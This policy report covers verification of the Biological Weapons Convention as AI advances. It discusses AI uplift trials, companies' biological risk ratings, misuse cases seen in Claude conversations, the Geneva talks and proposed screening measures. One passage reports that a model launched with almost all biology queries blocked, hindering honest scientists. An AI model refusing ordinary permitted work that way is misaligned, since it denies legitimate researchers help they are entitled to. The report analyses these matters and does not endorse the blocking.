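| Score on a test of practical virology knowledge | 5% | 28% |

AI clearly helped with tasks done on a computer. The paper reports an overall gain of 4.16 times, which seems to be an odds ratio. In the laboratory, AI made no significant difference to the main result, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could not rule out AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

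Other evidence is just as mixed. Chan and colleagues describe two earlier studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, that found AI gave no significant benefit over the internet. Bengio and colleagues report a later study in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. They say better evidence is scarce because a realistic trial might break the law, so researchers have to test harmless substitutes.

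These studies all bear mainly on terrorists and lone attackers. Catching them is a job for national police and regulators under Article IV, and international inspectors would rarely meet them. States already have trained biologists, so Chan and colleagues expect AI to give them a smaller relative boost, though it could matter more in absolute terms because states can combine AI with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. The worry for verifiers is that a government could run a serious programme from a few ordinary rooms.

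### How companies rate their own models

AI companies' risk ratings give some idea of what AI adds for skilled teams. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses the level CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and the higher level CB-2 for help with novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the CB-2 threshold as the point where a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel weapon.

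In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2. In September it held its judgment about Claude Fable 5.1 and novel weapons "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

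OpenAI and Google took similar precautions in 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the company gave the system of that name a "High" biological rating without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's rules.

These ratings deserve some weight because the companies can test their models without safeguards, which outsiders usually can't do. But each company is judging its own product, and failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than observing it. MCNAIR's reviewers also point out that Anthropic's rating depends heavily on tests that people must run by hand, which makes them harder for others to repeat.

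### Hostile or peaceful?

An AI company can sometimes see research develop in more detail than any inspector could. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could serve medicine or weapons. Some had links to state programmes, and one proposal involved a military research institute. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

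Even so, Anthropic could not reliably tell what the scientists intended. It did not claim they meant harm, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company chose to err on the side of caution. That choice also hinders honest scientists, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

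Of the evidence in these sources, this is perhaps the most discouraging for verification. Anthropic had the scientists' own questions and drafts, which is more than investigators under the draft protocol could have counted on, and still couldn't settle the matter. The difficulty predates AI. Many Soviet weapons scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so their notes might not have settled it either.

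Records of AI use can still contain clues that inspectors would not find in a freezer. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national programme. The reason may be innocent, such as commercial secrecy, but an investigator would want to ask about it. For now, such clues are more like intelligence than verification. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so other governments cannot check its account from the published report. Companies also cannot see what people do with models they have downloaded.

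### Five years between decisions

The Convention's next two Review Conferences are due in 2027 and 2032. Since the last Review Conference, success rates for designed proteins have risen from one in a thousand to one in two, and the first AI-written virus genomes have appeared. If the 2027 conference adopted a list of agents or a rule about which laboratories must report, and left changes to the 2032 conference, the list or rule could be badly out of date for years.

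Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer raised this problem in August 2026. He chairs the Working Group that states set up in 2022 to strengthen the Convention. According to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), he cited the AI-designed viruses and warned that a gap "may emerge" between such advances and states' ability to govern them. He wanted decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect at once. The technology has already moved faster than the meetings, and nobody can say how wide the gap will be by 2032.

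### Would states want the weapons?

All this matters less if governments have little interest in biological weapons, which is what Cross and Carus argue. They count only about two dozen countries that have run organised programmes since 1900, with a peak of ten at once in the late 1970s. In 2025 the United States accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes and raised concerns about Iran and China. Even if all four have one, the number is low by historical standards.

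Most past biological weapons programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War are the only large-scale use that Cross and Carus accept. They conclude that states mostly avoided these weapons because they had little military use. A contagious agent could spread back to the attacker's own people, a risk that COVID-19 highlighted. A secret arsenal also deters nobody, and Britain, France and the United States gave theirs up and relied on nuclear weapons.

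Cross and Carus argue that technology rarely drove the decision to start a biological weapons programme. Ambitious scientific advisers, rival bureaucracies and security services looking for ways to kill opponents often mattered more, and some programmes existed before anyone looked for a military use for them. Biology has advanced enormously in recent decades without a matching rise in known programmes. Cross and Carus therefore reject the idea that AI will set off an arms race.

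Some scholars stress how hard it is to make biological weapons in practice. James Revill and John Borrie argue that a militarily useful programme needs money, facilities and long experience. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel emphasise the skills that scientists learn only by working together in the lab. Kaelber mentions biologists who go further and doubt that AI will add anything to what the best human virus designers can do.

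The 2026 evidence weakens that last view most. AI wrote complete, working genomes, although experts chose and tested them and the viruses were very simple. Cross and Carus called AI's effect on novices and people with moderate skills "untested and unproven", but it has since been tested. The laboratory trial gives some support to those who stress practical skill, while the computer trial shows that AI removes part of the difficulty. Neither tested large-scale production or delivery, where the sceptics' case remains strong.

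Their argument about motives still holds. Anthropic's cases show that scientists with state links want to use AI for dual-use research, which is very different from a government deciding to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably keep offensive biological and chemical programmes, but this is not evidence that AI led any of them to start.

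The weak point in Cross and Carus's argument predates AI. They can only count programmes that somebody discovered, and they acknowledge that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme. They may be right that few states want to start a pandemic. But the uses they consider most likely are assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, and a state could prepare for those with a programme small enough for inspectors to miss.

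## Proposals for checking compliance and the talks in Geneva

Governments are not currently negotiating an inspection system. The Working Group in Geneva is trying to agree on a report to the 2027 Review Conference. On verification, the report would only start another round of talks. Most of the other proposals would work outside the treaty.

### Seven topics and a consensus rule

The 2022 Review Conference opened the Working Group to every state party and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. Its recommendations have to cover seven topics:

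- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for states exposed to a biological attack, under Article VII
- organisation, staffing and money

Verification and foreign aid are on the same list because of a bargain in the Convention. States gave up biological weapons, and in Article X they promised each other the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Some governments think sanctions and refused export licences break that promise. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), states reached consensus at the 2022 conference largely because they agreed to do more about Article X.

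The Working Group also decides by consensus, so one state can block the whole report. Russia used this power in December 2024, when many delegations wanted a Special Conference in 2025 to set up two new bodies, one for science advice and one for cooperation, without waiting for the other topics. Russia objected that the Working Group's mandate did not allow this. The United States and 38 other countries, most of them European, argued in a joint paper that it did, but the paper made no difference because the Special Conference would have needed consensus too.

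### Science advice and cooperation

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, describes what the new bodies would do. Delegates have since changed many details, but all four bodies below were still in the text in August 2026.

| Body | Members | Job | Meetings per year (October 2025 draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science Review Group | One expert from each state that wants to take part | Review topics that the states parties choose | 4 days |
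| Science Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Turn the review into findings and recommendations | 6 days |
| Cooperation Steering Group | 20 states | Recommend aid projects | 4 days |
| Open-ended group on verification | All states parties | Develop possible compliance measures | 20 days (provisional) |

The science bodies would let governments get expert advice without waiting years for the next Review Conference. If a laboratory announced in 2028 a result like the AI-written phages, experts could assess it and report to governments within a year or so. They could also propose a temporary group of up to 15 specialists to study one question in depth. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the Review Group would report every year and that each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

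The experts could only advise. Delegates still disagree about whether the annual Meeting of States Parties can make substantive decisions or only a Review Conference can. If only a Review Conference can, governments could receive a clear warning in 2028 and be unable to act on it together until 2032. The outcome would determine how useful the scientific advice is, though the dispute seems too small to hold up a treaty.

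The main objection to the science bodies is that governments would nominate the experts, who would have to agree by consensus, so politics could weaken the science. The draft partly addresses this by having experts serve as individuals and disclose conflicts of interest, and by including minority views in their reports. In August delegates asked what would happen to an expert who hid a conflict, but did not settle the question. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, who has sat on such committees, thinks the risk to an expert's reputation makes people take disclosure seriously. That is probably true of academics, but less so of a scientist whose government wanted the conflict hidden.

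The cooperation body would pay for projects such as laboratory training, disease surveillance and help with national biosecurity laws. The Steering Group would pick the projects, and the annual meeting would approve them as a single package. The funding would help states that fail to report or regulate because they lack staff, but it would not help detect a state that conceals a weapons programme.

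Its weak point is funding. India recalled that negotiators had originally planned to finance the fund from members' dues, but made contributions voluntary to win consensus. The United States then objected to letting donors other than states parties contribute, while everyone else who spoke on the point wanted to allow other donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not.

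The October draft would also increase the Implementation Support Unit's staff from four to seven and let the unit continue without being renewed every five years.

### A group to discuss verification

The fourth body is the only one that deals directly with the Convention's lack of inspectors. It would study on-site and off-site checks, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate an alleged violation, and whether the Convention needs its own organisation. It would also consider costs and how to protect trade and defence secrets. Governments could run practice inspections with industry and submit the results, adding to those of the two trials from the VEREX years.

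In August the Netherlands, which led the small-group talks on verification, found a compromise on what the group would discuss. Its three topics follow Article I: prohibited activities; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. The plenary accepted the text without dispute, according to a United Nations transcript of the 21 August meeting. The wording kept the general purpose criterion at the centre of the talks, so the group could not avoid the problem of intent by discussing only a list of agents.

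The group would have no authority to create a verification system. It would report by consensus to the Review Conference due in 2032, unless states called a Special Conference sooner. If the group produced only recommendations, and governments then negotiated for as long as they did from 1995 to 2001, they would not have a treaty text until about 2038.

VEREX already studied verification in 1993, but only from a scientific and technical standpoint. The new group would also consider politics, law, institutions and money, the areas where the draft protocol ran into much of its trouble. It could also reassess the old measures now that sequencing is cheap and satellite images are better. A new study seems worthwhile, though it is a modest result for four years of talks.

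Governments disagree about what the Geneva talks should produce. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes a split in February between delegations that want every verification measure to be legally binding and those that would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding measures. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". India wanted any arrangement to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner" to all states parties. The October draft also leaves the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate unchanged, so states that want to return to that group's negotiations have not given up their claim to do so.

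### The quarrel over exports

The hardest argument in August was about export controls, which had also divided delegations in 2001. India and Norway led the search for a compromise.

Under one proposal in the Geneva talks, national rules on transfers should be consistent with the Convention, "including inter alia Article X". Iran, China, Cuba and Belarus supported the mention of Article X. France, Germany, Britain and Japan wanted to mention only "the Convention", since that covers every article. The United States offered to accept the mention of Article X if the text also encouraged help with implementing the whole treaty, including Article III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons. Cuba and China refused, and Iran proposed a new paragraph against using Article III to restrict peaceful trade.

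That afternoon delegates argued over whether a cooperation body "may", "should" or "will" report on its discussions. The United States wanted "may" and Iran wanted "will", according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. The choice matters because a compulsory report on obstacles to trade could become a yearly list of complaints about American and European export controls.

According to Guthrie, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the text. Russia mainly wanted to preserve consensus in the new bodies. It also pressed states to consider its proposal for yearly reports on military laboratories abroad, a subject related to its accusations about Ukraine. The United States also raised objections in August.

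### What 93.5% agreement means

Delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The share was about half in December 2025 and 75% in February. This is real progress, but a deal was not as close as the percentage makes it look.

The figure combines two kinds of agreement. The chair, Frederico Meyer, marks text green when delegations accept it in a formal meeting and yellow when they accept it in informal talks. On the first day in August he tried to turn the yellow text green, but a delegation objected to the first paragraph, and others followed. This may be partly because small delegations cannot attend several talks at once, so they sometimes first see a compromise in the plenary.

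Even green text is provisional, because states can withdraw their consent to any part until they adopt the whole text. Meyer told delegates on 20 August that he had "no doubt" they would reopen green text in December, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. He later gave a figure of 98.2%, but that included text in square brackets, which is still in dispute.

The percentage also measures the amount of text, not its importance. At the start of the week, Meyer had set aside some of the most divisive subjects, including the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting. Disagreement over a few words on either subject could prevent the other 93.5% from being adopted.

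The last session opened on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them in a video message to reach consensus that week and to give the new bodies enough people and money. "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it," he said, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) lists three things he said the Convention lacks: a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for cooperation and a way to verify compliance. The draft report would create the first two.

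Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie thinks many states would then refuse to spend another four years on a similar exercise. The annual meeting of 14 to 16 December was due to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference, which has the final say on any recommendations.

### An AI verification system

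President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it or who would act on its results. The Working Group's draft could accommodate such a project, since the verification group would consider whether new technology makes new measures possible.

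AI would probably be most useful for reading reports and records. Nobody now has the job of checking the yearly reports. A model could compare them with open sources and list the discrepancies for a person to examine. National regulators could use similar software to check inventories and access logs.

Smith and colleagues, in their 2026 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, see AI as an aid to analysts, not a judge of compliance. The rarity of weapons work supports their view, because even accurate software would mostly flag innocent institutions. Suppose software screened the 17,000 or so institutions that published biology papers in 2022, and ten of them were working on weapons. If it caught all ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, it would raise about 170 false alarms, and only one flag in 18 would be right. Analysts could review all 180 cases, but a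 guilty government could cite the false alarms in its defense.

Better software would reduce the false alarms, but it would not supply information that a state leaves out of its records. Anthropic's experience suggests that even detailed records may not be enough to determine what a scientist intends. Russia would also have little reason to trust a finding from an American system that used American intelligence. Governments could build and test a shared system instead, but they would first have to agree on the data, the code and what to do when the system flags something, which would require another negotiation much like the one in Geneva.

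### Checks outside the treaty

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has worked on three measures that do not need the agreement of the Convention's members. The first is a Joint Assessment Mechanism for outbreaks of unknown origin. The World Health Organization investigates outbreaks as health problems, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism investigates alleged attacks. If nobody knows whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, it may not clearly fall under either one's responsibility. NTI proposes that a team under the UN Secretary-General collect the medical, genetic and other evidence and assess where the outbreak came from.

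A government with something to hide could keep a standing team out and withhold samples. The team could still start early on evidence from other countries, without anyone accusing a government of an attack, but it would not help against a weapon that stayed in storage.

The second measure is DNA synthesis screening. NTI helped set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva that develops standards and free software for companies that make DNA. The companies check what a customer has ordered and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. IBBIS cannot compel them to screen, and a state could make DNA in its own laboratories, so screening is mainly a defence against individuals and small groups. Customer checks remain useful when AI makes sequences harder to recognise, because they do not depend on the sequence.

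Under the third measure, managed access, developers would offer the riskier biological design tools to users only after checking their identity and purpose. This could give developers the records of use that they lack when anyone can download a model. It would come too late for tools already in circulation, and it could shut out honest scientists, especially those at little-known institutions in poorer countries. The same complaint is behind the dispute over exports in Geneva. Developers could shut out fewer scientists by restricting only the few tools with high potential for misuse.

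NTI does not treat these measures as a replacement for the treaty. In its *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix support the Geneva talks but warn that new bodies will matter only if states give them resources, expertise and political support.

### Is an agreement worth seeking?

A sceptic could conclude that governments should stop seeking an international agreement. The Soviet Union joined the Convention and cheated on a huge scale. Under the consensus rule, any state that wants to hide a programme can help write the inspection rules or block them. Governments could instead put the effort into intelligence, vaccines and screening, and would not have to wait until the 2030s for results.

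Guthrie reports that some delegates are already talking privately about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of Article X and so would avoid the argument over trade and aid. The Protocol could support better investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice for those investigations. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it offers no basis for checking whether a state is developing or storing them.

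A treaty will not stop a determined violator, and governments need defences that work without one, as sceptics argue. But governments can build those defences while the talks continue, and a few weeks of meetings a year cost very little. Intelligence agencies may also find a suspicious site but fail to persuade anyone else, as happened when the United States accused other governments without publishing its evidence. An agreed right to visit such sites would let other states test the claim. Today the Convention obliges governments to cooperate only with investigations started by the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.
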